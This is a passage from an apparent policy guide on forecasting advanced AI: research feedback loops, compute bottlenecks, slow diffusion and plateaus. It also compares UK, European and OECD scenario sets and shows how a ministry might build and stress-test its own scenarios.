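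If research feedback is as strong as its proponents think, each new model over the next year or two should speed up research more than the previous one did, and capability should keep rising even when the supply of chips grows more slowly. Much of this could happen inside laboratories before any product appears, so a government that waits for visible economic effects would lose most of its warning. To act earlier, it would need access to the laboratories' internal measurements and a team that could respond to them.

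### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a runaway loop is that AI systems doing research would need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training runs that did not feed directly into a released model.

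Suppose each new idea takes a month to work out and a month to test. AI that does the thinking ten times faster shortens the cycle from 2 months to 1.1, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double the speed, because the test still takes a month. AI could exceed that limit by choosing better experiments or finding ways to learn the same thing from cheaper ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and experimental compute to try to measure how far the former can substitute for the latter, but their results were inconclusive.

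Compute could also be a bottleneck because some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress had been 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, because nobody has enough chips to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400.

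The history may be misleading, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have looked for algorithms that worked better on the chips they had. Data from a period of rapid growth in computing power cannot show how well that search would go.

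Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their model adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. The condition in Cunningham and colleagues also allows for economic loops and adds the strengths of all the loops together, so a research loop of 0.56 would need economic loops totaling at least 0.44 to meet it.

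Those economic loops are slower because somebody has to earn or raise the money and then build the data centres. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but it may not keep up that pace. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects because of local opposition.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making the code that runs on each chip more efficient. If that code already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double, and after that the slower parts of the work determine the pace. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The bottleneck argument is a good reason to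 doubt that capability will increase a thousandfold on today's chips. But it is not very reassuring for the ministry, because even a two-year spurt would be enough to overtake an institution that takes six years to build.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, the best-known proponents of slow diffusion, set out their view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). As the technology publisher O'Reilly summarises it, AI is powerful and important, but even true AGI would take decades to spread fully through the economy. After a successful demonstration, a firm adopting AI still has to connect it to existing systems, train people, satisfy regulators, protect itself against new security risks and persuade staff to work differently.

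AI's overall effect on productivity depends on several quantities that multiply together. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 30% on the tasks it can do, those tasks make up 20% of the work in a firm that has reorganised, and such firms account for a quarter of the economy. Productivity across the economy then rises by roughly 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.5%. A better model that doubles the gain on each task raises that to 3%. Much larger gains require using AI for more tasks and in more firms, and both depend largely on managers, regulators and training.

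Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay in productivity gains, which economists explain with a "productivity J-curve". Firms first spend time and money on new skills and ways of working, and most of the measurable benefit comes later. One therefore can't tell from flat productivity in the early years whether a technology will eventually transform the economy.

The economic evidence so far fits slow diffusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. They also describe a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which consultants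 using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the AI's abilities but much worse work on tasks outside them. Firms have to learn where that boundary lies, and it moves with each new model.

Much of this evidence is old for a fast-moving technology. The Danish data and the consulting experiment predate AI that can work alone for hours, and the executives' answers cover years when AI was much weaker. Official statistics may also miss some of the benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that generative AI is worth substantially more to its users than AI companies earn from it. O'Reilly puts little weight on surveys of corporate attitudes, having seen companies adopt the internet and open-source software gradually and then suddenly.

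A more fundamental objection is that AI, unlike electricity, might help deploy itself by learning on the job and adapting to a firm's systems. Nobody can test this argument properly until such AI exists, and AI with this ability would not remove the need for factories, robots or regulatory approval.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the next few years should bring steady growth at companies that sell AI applications, continued human checking of AI's work, and many pilot projects that are slow to reach everyday use. AI capabilities may still rise quickly. Job losses across several industries at once would be evidence against their view, and so would AI succeeding in medicine and law as it has in programming.

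A government that expects slow diffusion can invest in skills and in helping ordinary firms adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that past technological revolutions shifted power towards the countries that spread a technology widely, whether or not they invented it.

Slow diffusion offers little reassurance to the ministry with 100 units, because its threshold is a capability rather than a level of adoption. Slow diffusion could even make the ministry's problem harder, because hospitals and utilities might be slow to adopt AI for their own defence, while an attacker needs only one working system.

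### A plateau, perhaps followed by a late surprise

In the plateau model, AI companies keep building larger systems, but each increase in computing power gives less improvement on unfamiliar problems. Investors lose patience, spending falls and progress slows until someone finds a different method.

Data could be the first input to run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that training language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Companies can train on AI-generated text and exercises instead, but it is unclear how far these can replace human writing.

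Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack a model of the physical world and the ability to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world rather than by predicting the next word. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has deeper doubts about how far neural networks can go on their own. Not all critics of current methods expect a long wait. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

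One version of this view directly contradicts the research feedback model. If current systems cannot produce the conceptual breakthrough needed to replace them, automated research will refine today's methods and then stop, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

The evidence for a plateau has weakened. Sarma and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models failed on unfamiliar variations of problems and reasoned inconsistently over several steps. Since then, AI has exceeded most forecasts, including on very hard mathematics. Performance on the tasks that models are trained for has also improved predictably as companies have increased computing power by several orders of magnitude. Proponents of a plateau can reasonably reply that high benchmark scores do not show that models can handle new situations, but this would be more convincing if they said in advance which tasks AI would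 still fail at in two years.

A plateau could also start with a shortage of funding. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still fund most of their spending. If AI diffuses slowly, revenue may fall short of what those investors expect, and spending on chips would fall even if the technology had not reached a limit. O'Reilly also considers a future in which utilities cannot supply enough power and companies put expensive chips into storage.

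The formula used earlier to illustrate the compute bottleneck also shows how a plateau could end suddenly. Suppose that, after some years, T is 100 but A is still 10, so capability is 1,000. If a new method then raises A to 100, capability jumps to 10,000 without any new chips. The longer companies keep adding computing power while ideas are scarce, the larger this jump could be. O'Reilly observes that the fibre-optic cables laid during the dot-com boom survived the crash and became cheap for the remaining firms. But AI chips have a short useful life, so the reserve of computing power would shrink unless someone kept replacing them.

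If a plateau is near, the largest training runs should soon produce smaller gains than expected on new kinds of task. Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether runs that cost $10 billion or more make AI better at unfamiliar reasoning, working out causes and solving long problems with many steps.

Planners who expect a plateau might save money by preparing less. They would then be poorly prepared for a late surprise, since governments tend to cut programmes that have had nothing to do for several years. A permanent institution like the one in Slow suits a plateau well, as long as parliament keeps paying for it after public interest fades.

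### The archetypes in RAND's review

Sarma and colleagues sort experts' views into three archetypes and divide one of them in two. Each combines positions on capability, diffusion, and takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it).

| Archetype | Capability | Diffusion and takeoff | Date | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current designs are enough, with small improvements | Diffusion probably rapid, takeoff compressed by AI research | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid social change |
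| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues but needs specific innovations | Diffusion uncertain, takeoff gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and monitor key indicators |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning reaches fundamental limits | Too early to discuss takeoff | 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI, avoid overpreparing and fund varied approaches |
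| Economic sceptic | May advance quickly | Diffusion slow, even if takeoff happens in laboratories | 2040s or later, for economic transformation | Treat capability and impact separately and respond to labour-market effects |

The dates are not directly comparable, because the economic sceptic's refers to a transformed economy and the others refer to AGI.

The word "takeoff" also causes confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures its speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it fast if that takes minutes to days and slow if it takes decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would bring far faster economic growth than any in history, so a minister who hears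 "slow" should ask which definition the speaker is using.

The table omits some combinations that a planner should consider. A new paradigm might arrive late and lead to a very fast takeoff, with plenty of chips already in place. Sarma and colleagues discuss another dangerous combination, in which capability advances rapidly inside labs while the economy hardly changes and outsiders see very little. They call the archetypes ideal types and note that many experts hold a mixture of views.

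### Using several models at once

A planner can use these models without first deciding which one is right. It is usually more productive to identify where they imply different actions.

| Decision | If research feedback is strong | If a plateau is near | If diffusion is also slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the ministry hire a small testing team in 2027? | Yes, urgently | Useful but not urgent | Same answer |
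| Should the ministry begin the permanent institution in 2027? | Only as part of a plan that works before 2033 | Yes | Same answer |
| Should a labour ministry begin mass retraining in 2027? | Yes, if employers adopt AI quickly | No | Wait for effects on jobs |

The ministry can set aside most of the argument about diffusion, because that argument changes neither of its answers. But a labour ministry should examine it closely, since even rapid progress in the laboratories would not justify mass retraining if employers take decades to change. As O'Reilly observes, borrowing hundreds of billions for data centres makes sense if AI soon transforms the economy, but investors may have to write off much of the money if AI spreads like an ordinary technology.

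Once a planner has found a disagreement that matters, the next task is to find an observation that would help settle it. The observation has to be much more likely under one model than under another. Suppose the minister thinks research feedback and a plateau are equally likely. The minister puts the chance that next year's AI systems will set new benchmark records at 90% with strong feedback and 80% with a plateau, since supporters of both models expect scores to keep rising. If the systems do set records, the probability of research feedback increases from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The records should therefore hardly change the plan, even though news reports might treat them as a breakthrough.

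Suppose that power shortages halve the growth of computing power for a year, yet capability still rises as fast as before. If the minister had given this outcome a 50% chance under strong research feedback and a 10% chance under a plateau, the probability of strong feedback rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. These numbers are invented, but writing down such estimates beforehand makes an inconvenient result harder to explain away. The minister should also reserve some probability for neither model being right, especially if both made the observation unlikely.

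Some of the most useful observations are not public. To measure the research loop, outsiders would need to know how much AI companies spend on human researchers, on experiments and on running AI researchers, and how much each new model contributes. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies devote to running AI for research. They ask companies to publish these figures and suggest easier substitutes, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

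Even an excellent observation can be useless if it comes too late. The minister has to choose in December 2026, and the results of the next generation of very large training runs may not be available for a year or more. If research feedback is strong, much of the time for building a team will have passed by then. The ministry could ask companies for their internal figures immediately, but it can't make the first hires depend on the answers.

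## Building a set of scenarios

Strong research feedback, a plateau and slow diffusion can combine in many ways, and a minister has time to think through only a few of them. Planners usually pick those few by one of two methods. They either cross two critical uncertainties to make a grid of four scenarios, or use general morphological analysis, in which they list more factors, rule out the combinations that could not occur and choose among the rest.

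### The two-by-two grid

To make a grid, planners choose two contrasting outcomes for each of the two uncertainties and write a story for each of the four cells. A recent example is the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which crosses progress in AI with the development of workers' skills to get four scenarios for 2030. In one, "Supercharged Progress", AI advances exponentially, many people are ready to work with it, and productivity rises sharply.

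The ministry with 100 units to spend could cross the arrival date of advanced AI with the length of the warning, meaning the time between the first small incident and the first large one:

| | Warning of a year or more | Warning of a few months |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrival before January 2033** | The ministry can enlarge a small team in time | The ministry has only its existing team and reserve |
| **Arrival after January 2033** | The institution is mature and parliament has seen the need for it | The institution is mature, so the short warning does little harm |

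Four scenarios fit on one page, and people remember them. Neighbouring cells in the grid differ in a single factor, so if an option works in one and fails in the next, everyone can see why. A group can also fill in the grid in a day without special training.

The drawback is that the grid leaves out every other factor. Wack's team at Shell made a grid like this for France, and the four futures it produced didn't help anyone make decisions. Limiting each factor to two outcomes is also crude. In the ministry's grid, "after January 2033" covers both 2034 and never, but an institution that waits a year has very different problems from one that waits indefinitely.

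A grid works best when its two factors are independent. The ministry's are not, because fast progress would probably also shorten the warning. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 40%, and the chance of a short warning is 80% if arrival is early and 20% if it is late. An early arrival with a short warning then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and a late arrival with a long warning has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The other two scenarios together cover only the remaining 20%. If the factors were perfectly linked, only two of the four scenarios would be possible.

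### General morphological analysis

Planners who want to use more than two factors can list the possible states of each one. For every two states of different factors, they then ask whether both could hold in the same future, a step called cross-consistency assessment. They delete every combination of states that contains an incompatible pair and choose their scenarios from the rest.

Reviewing pairs of factor states takes far less work than reviewing every full combination. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, point out that four factors with four states each give 256 combinations but only 96 pairs. Their own model of AI risk has 14 factors, four with four states and ten with three. That makes 15,116,544 combinations, more than anyone could read through, but only 981 pairs.

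The drawback of this saving is that a single judgement about a pair can rule out many futures. In a model of that size, rejecting one pair of states from two three-state factors removes a ninth of all combinations, or nearly 1.7 million.

A planner might build scenarios from three factors: AI progress (stalls, continues or accelerates), the automation of AI research (partial or full) and diffusion (slow or fast). These give 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, combinations. The planner might then reject two pairs, "stalls with full automation" and "accelerates with partial automation". Each pair occurs once with slow diffusion and once with fast, so rejecting both removes four combinations and leaves eight.

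| Progress | Automation of AI research | With slow diffusion | With fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Partial | Keep | Keep |
| Stalls | Full | Strike out | Strike out |
| Continues | Partial | Keep | Keep |
| Continues | Full | Keep | Keep |
| Accelerates | Partial | Strike out | Strike out |
| Accelerates | Full | Keep | Keep |

The planner rules out the first pair because progress would hardly stop in a world where AI did all the AI research. This reasoning holds if the stall begins soon, because AI would then never become good enough to take over the research. But if automation comes first, progress could still stall, because the automated researchers could run short of chips or need a new method they cannot find. The pair may or may not be a contradiction, since the planner has not specified when the stall begins.

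The second exclusion is harder to defend. Even a research loop too weak to sustain itself could speed up progress considerably while people still did much of the research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this may already be happening. The planner could keep the exclusion by defining "accelerates" to mean acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs. Even then, under some assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues' formula allows, the loop becomes self-sustaining before automation is complete.

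The planner should therefore restore the two accelerating combinations, bringing the total to ten. The planner should also either put a date on the stall or restore the other two combinations. The reason for every exclusion is worth writing down, if only so that someone else can find the bad ones.

### The British government's two sets

The UK has built a set of AI scenarios twice, so it is possible to see how such a set ages. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) came from a 2023 project that informed that November's AI Safety Summit. The Office, which advises ministers, started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 under each heading, giving 32 (2⁵) combinations. It acknowledged that two outcomes per heading were unrealistically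 few, but said it needed the simplification to keep the number manageable.

The Office then compared every outcome with every other and removed implausible combinations until 13 remained. Experts voted on the 13, and the Office settled on five. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government took part in the workshops and reviews. One weakness of voting is that the five most popular scenarios may not be the five that differ most from one another. Two of the five, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", overlapped so much that the Office later merged them.

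The revision, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026. It has six uncertainties because reviewers' comments led the Office to separate the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. It also replaces the two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
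|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the public can afford the best systems. The ends of each scale mark what is plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI far better than that of 2026, which writes nearly all code but struggles with long, open-ended tasks.

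In 2023 the Office described the low end of that scale as AI limited to "call and response" under human supervision. By 2026 AI had already passed that point, with agents carrying out long tasks on their own.

An annex to the revision explains how and why each scenario changed. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the Office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, since companies could find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. Its adoption score fell from 2 to 1 to represent the lowest level the Office considers plausible. Its access score rose because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably remain available (the annex gives the new score as 2, but the scenario itself gives it as 3). "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 to represent a slowdown.

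The other changes corrected the logic of the old set or widened its range. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", now Transformation Economy, the adoption score rose from 3 to 5, because AI could hardly displace workers on a large scale unless most firms used it. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" became Take-Off, and its safety score dropped from 4 to 1 when it absorbed the themes of the scenario it merged with. The merger left room for Augmented Growth, a new scenario in which AI is secure, most people keep their jobs and the economy booms. The Office had deliberately left out any largely favourable future in 2023, but added this one to balance risks with opportunities.

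In the revised set, the Office generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to more adoption, but it says this may be wrong if access, law, organisations or culture stand in the way. Every scenario in the table with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, so none covers the slow diffusion of very capable AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A labour ministry that tested a retraining programme on these five scenarios would therefore not test it against a future in which AI is powerful but retraining can wait. The Office also warns that shortages of chips, data and energy could restrict the use of AI in many of the scenarios, and that public trust could matter more than they suggest.

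A chapter on using the scenarios recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they run a policy through all five scenarios and note where it fails and how to fix it. In the third exercise, they add a shock to a scenario, such as the failure of a policy they were counting on or the sudden end of a trend. The scenarios are deliberately general, and the Office encourages each department to write its own versions.

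The Department of Health and Social Care dropped both of the slow scenarios because it took very capable AI for granted and saw the open question for the health service as how to deploy and govern it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector. This is a reasonable way to study deployment, but the department cannot use these three scenarios to test whether it is about to spend heavily on AI that arrives late or works less well than promised.

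### The European and OECD sets

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used morphological analysis. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that they judged roughly independent, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. They dropped job losses because those result from other factors, and public backlash because it has its effect through other factors. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

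The researchers discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and they published their reasons, some of which look weak:

- **They ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research,** because they thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without it. But governments can race for something they only expect to exist. In the British Open Frontier scenario, rivalry is intense although AI progress has slowed.
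- **They ruled out a developer with a year's lead alongside a narrow American lead over China,** unless there was a treaty. As they word the two factors, however, both would be true if the leading developer were Chinese.
- **They left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** They did not think this unlikely, but considered misuse more important for policymakers. Anyone who tests a ban on such models against this set will see its benefits more clearly than its costs.

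They also set aside combinations in which AI research is not automated and nobody has a reliable way of making very advanced AI share its developer's goals, because that problem seemed less pressing without automation. Together, the four rules would leave 210 combinations. The researchers then used their judgement to group similar futures into about ten, which they revised with the help of 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry.

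Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Advanced AI* to build five scenarios, called the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with more than one ending. In the Plateau, for example, a huge training run in 2027 either yields little, and AI becomes a modest and widely available tool, or succeeds, and criminals later use an open-weight rival to the new system for a wave of cyberattacks. The paper places the five scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. Although the method was meant to avoid a two-axis grid, the chart serves only as a guide for readers.

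The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), varying only AI capability. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues describe each outcome by rating AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Two variants of each scenario cover uneven progress, such as AI that works well on a computer but not in the physical world. They concluded from the evidence and expert interviews that none of the four scenarios could be ruled out.

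The OECD's range of scenarios starts lower than the British one. In its lowest scenario, progress stalls and AI in 2030 is about as good as it was in October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends. The British office, writing eight months later, did not include a complete halt. AI has improved since October 2025, so a planner who uses the OECD's stall scenario should start it from a higher level.

Which set to borrow depends on the decision. The OECD's set contains no assumptions about adoption or politics, which makes it the easiest to adapt, but a ministry that needs such assumptions has to add its own. The other two sets cover more factors and therefore build in more judgements about which developments occur together.

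### How many, how extreme, and whose policies

Two scenarios tend to become a good future and a bad one. With three, people are inclined to take the middle one as the forecast. With more than about five, people begin to mix the scenarios up. A numerical model can generate thousands of scenarios for a computer to test, but nobody can discuss that many in a meeting. The decision is the best guide to how many scenarios to use. Futures that call for the same action can share a scenario, and a future that calls for different actions at different times may need splitting.

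Extreme scenarios are useful up to the point where the options stop differing. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, neither Fast nor Slow has a team ready, so that scenario does little to help the minister choose between them. An arrival in 2029 is far more informative, because only Fast has a team in place by then. People also tend to dismiss very extreme scenarios. Leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center, for example, rejected scenarios about commercial spaceflight that now look tame.

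But planners who include only what experts find plausible today may set the limits too narrowly, as the British did at the low end in 2023. If the current plan doesn't fail in any of the scenarios, they are probably too mild.

Planners also have to decide whether to include their own side's policies. The UK's Government Office for Science left new UK government action out of both sets of scenarios, so that officials could add a policy and see what difference it made. If a scenario already contains a successful regulator, it can't show whether the country needs one. Leaving out new policies does make the scenarios somewhat less realistic, and the office itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

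Excluding one's own policy completely is also difficult. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have agreed on safety standards. The Centre for Future Generations instead made an international agreement one of its nine factors, although it writes for the kind of policymakers who would negotiate one. A workable rule is to leave out whatever the decision-maker controls and include what others might do. The ministry should leave out its own 100 units of spending but include whether parliament makes developers submit to tests. The rule suits a small country better than the United States, whose own policy is one of the main causes of what happens next.

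### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

None of these organisations assigned probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as out of scope, and Hobbs and colleagues thought the future of AI was too uncertain to estimate them. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to engage with each possibility and the decisions that could lead there.

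There are good reasons not to assign probabilities to scenarios. A reader who sees "60%" next to one scenario may plan for that one and ignore the rest. A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true as written. If it contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Finally, a planner can't divide 100% among scenarios that overlap, and the British office expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its own.

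On the other hand, anyone who divides a budget between scenarios is weighting them, even if they never write the weights down. Without published weights, readers supply their own, which nobody can challenge. Many will treat the scenarios as equally likely, so their weights will depend on how the future was divided up. A rapid acceleration is one of the OECD's four scenarios and one of the UK's five, so these readers would give it a 25% chance after reading one document and 20% after reading the other, only because the UK has one more scenario. Wack found a rough probability useful for showing Shell's managers how unlikely their favourite future was.

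Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of every state of every factor, then averaged the ratings to score each pair of states. These averages may help rank the pairs, but they are not the probability that both states will occur. For example, if one state has a 60% chance and another has a 40% chance, the average is 50%, but the chance of both occurring is at most 40%, and only 24% if they are independent.

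A sensible compromise is to write the scenarios without probabilities, then assign probabilities to broad classes of future that forecasters can estimate, such as "advanced AI arrives before 2033". The minister may not need a precise figure. Suppose a small team costs 30 units and would prevent 600 units of harm if advanced AI came early, and nothing otherwise. The team is worth funding if the chance of an early arrival is above 30/600, or 5%, so someone who puts that chance at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% can both vote for it.

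### Signs of a bad set

Sometimes everyone in the room believes in one scenario and doesn't take the others seriously. A planner can check for this by asking people to write down privately which scenario they would bet on. If nearly all of them choose the same one, the discussion will probably return to planning for a single forecast. Grids can cause a similar problem when each axis runs from good to bad. One corner is then the future everybody wants, as Supercharged Progress presumably is for most employers, and people start discussing how to get there before asking what to do if they can't.

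An assumption that all the scenarios share is harder to notice because none of them contradicts it. The simplest way to find one is to list everything that is true in every scenario and ask for the evidence. Some shared assumptions are reasonable, but somebody should have to defend them. The list for the British set would include the link between capability and adoption, and the list for the health department's version would also include very capable AI by 2030.

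A set of scenarios can also be varied and well argued but useless, because no scenario in it would change a decision. To check for this, the planner finds the best option in each scenario and compares them. If the same option is best in every scenario, it may be robust, or the scenarios may vary things the decision does not depend on. For example, four scenarios that differed only in how fast offices adopted AI would not change the ministry's choice.

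### Three scenarios for the ministry

Diffusion does not affect the ministry's choice, so the 12 combinations reduce to six pairs of progress and automation, which the ministry can group by when advanced AI arrives. Both accelerating pairs lead to an early arrival, and both continuing pairs can lead to one in the mid-2030s. If progress stalls with research only partly automated, advanced AI may not arrive within the budget period. If progress stalls only after AI has taken over all AI research, AI has probably already passed the ministry's threshold, so that pair belongs with the early arrivals.

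| | Early acceleration | Steady rise | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | AI speeds up AI research, whether or not it takes over all of it | Continues at about its earlier pace | Slows sharply from 2028 until someone finds a new method |
| First small incidents | Early 2029 | 2030 | A few, too minor to hold public attention |
| Advanced AI arrives | Mid-2029 | 2034 | Not by the end of 2036, and perhaps suddenly after that |
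| What goes wrong for Slow | The institution is more than three years from ready, and the warning lasts only months | Nothing | The institution has little to do, and parliament may not renew its budget after 2036 |

Steady rise is the same as the minister's ghost scenario. It belongs in the set for the same reason that Wack kept a surprise-free scenario in his. Because it is the obvious favourite, the planner should list everything that has to go right in it, as Wack did with his three miracles. In steady rise, AI research must bring no large speed-up, several years of small incidents must come before a large one, and specialists must be willing to work for civil-service pay.

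None of the three scenarios has advanced AI arriving in 2031 or 2032, when Fast's team is out of date and Slow's institution is not yet ready. So the ministry should also try a version of Early acceleration in which it arrives in 2031.

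## Writing a scenario out and playing it through

The ministry's three scenarios are still only a few lines in a table. They show when advanced AI arrives, but not whether a plan would work. "Small team ready, reserve available" leaves out who asks for the reserve, who has to approve it and what it can buy. To fill in these details, planners write the scenario as a dated sequence of events, repeatedly asking what happens next. For each step they have to name an actor, the actor's reason for acting, the money or powers required, and anything that must already be in place. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* this way, one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

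### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends the same exercise for anyone proposing a policy. The proposer tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The project thinks many proposals for handling AGI would fail this test, and gives simplified examples of how they would fail.

| Weakness | Example of a proposal | What its supporter finds on writing it out |
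|---|---|---|
| Empty appeal to shared values | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | There is no actual proposal yet |
| Bad analogy | Retrain displaced workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AGI may also be able to do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined goal | Beat China to AGI | Nobody has decided what to do with a one-year lead |
| Ignored incentives | An international safety agreement | Countries that would otherwise be racing look for ways out of it |
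| Inconsistency | A US–China pause before AI overtakes the best programmers | Neither side can reliably check whether the other has paused |
| Missing the main problem | Make developers liable for harm | A developer with a rival two months behind still has to choose between losing its lead and using AI it may not control |

The pause comes from the project's work on a scenario of what the US government should do. Its writers had the two countries agree to stop, then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed their current policy priorities. Someone arguing for a pause in general terms could easily have missed that this technology takes time to develop.

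The liability example is easier to dispute. A supporter could reply that liability is meant to prevent misuse, or that it is one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. It suggests testing a partial measure by adding it to the writer's default story and seeing whether the outcome changes. If it doesn't, the writer should look for a version of the story in which the measure does change the outcome, and ask how much they had to alter the story to get that result.

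The project checks for ignored incentives by asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. The minister's ghost scenario does badly on this test because it has developers lending the ministry their newest systems before release. In a close race, a developer would lose time by doing so and might leak its methods. The writer should expect the developer to refuse unless a law or a contract changes its incentives.

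A reader of the project's essay objected that leaders often don't follow their incentives, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls. The reader thought a public insult from Xi Jinping could shift American AI policy even though it wouldn't change the national interest. The project had already conceded in a footnote that actors make mistakes or fail to coordinate, and asked only that writers give the reason when an actor departs from its interests.

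The objection is a good reason not to treat the equilibrium as a prediction. Counting pride as one of a leader's incentives would not help, because almost any behaviour would then pass the test. A planner can still use the test to find where a plan depends on someone being unusually generous or careless. It is then worth writing a second version of the scenario in which one important leader acts out of anger or vanity, to see whether the plan still works.

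Passing the test is not enough reason to adopt a policy. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid, which a client can reasonably demand without promising the firm the contract. It also acknowledges several drawbacks. Scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles. Readers can't tell which details the writer is sure of or which ones matter to the argument, so they may argue over trivia. Writers can become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. The project considers anchoring on a single story perhaps the biggest risk, and tries to reduce it by writing several scenarios with different starting points. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, for instance, opens with a four-way race in early 2027.

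### The price of detail

Detail makes a story easier to test but less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step has an 80% chance instead, that chance falls to about 11%. Each step would need a chance of about 93% for the whole sequence to be as likely as not. The steps don't have to be independent, because each percentage already takes the earlier steps into account.

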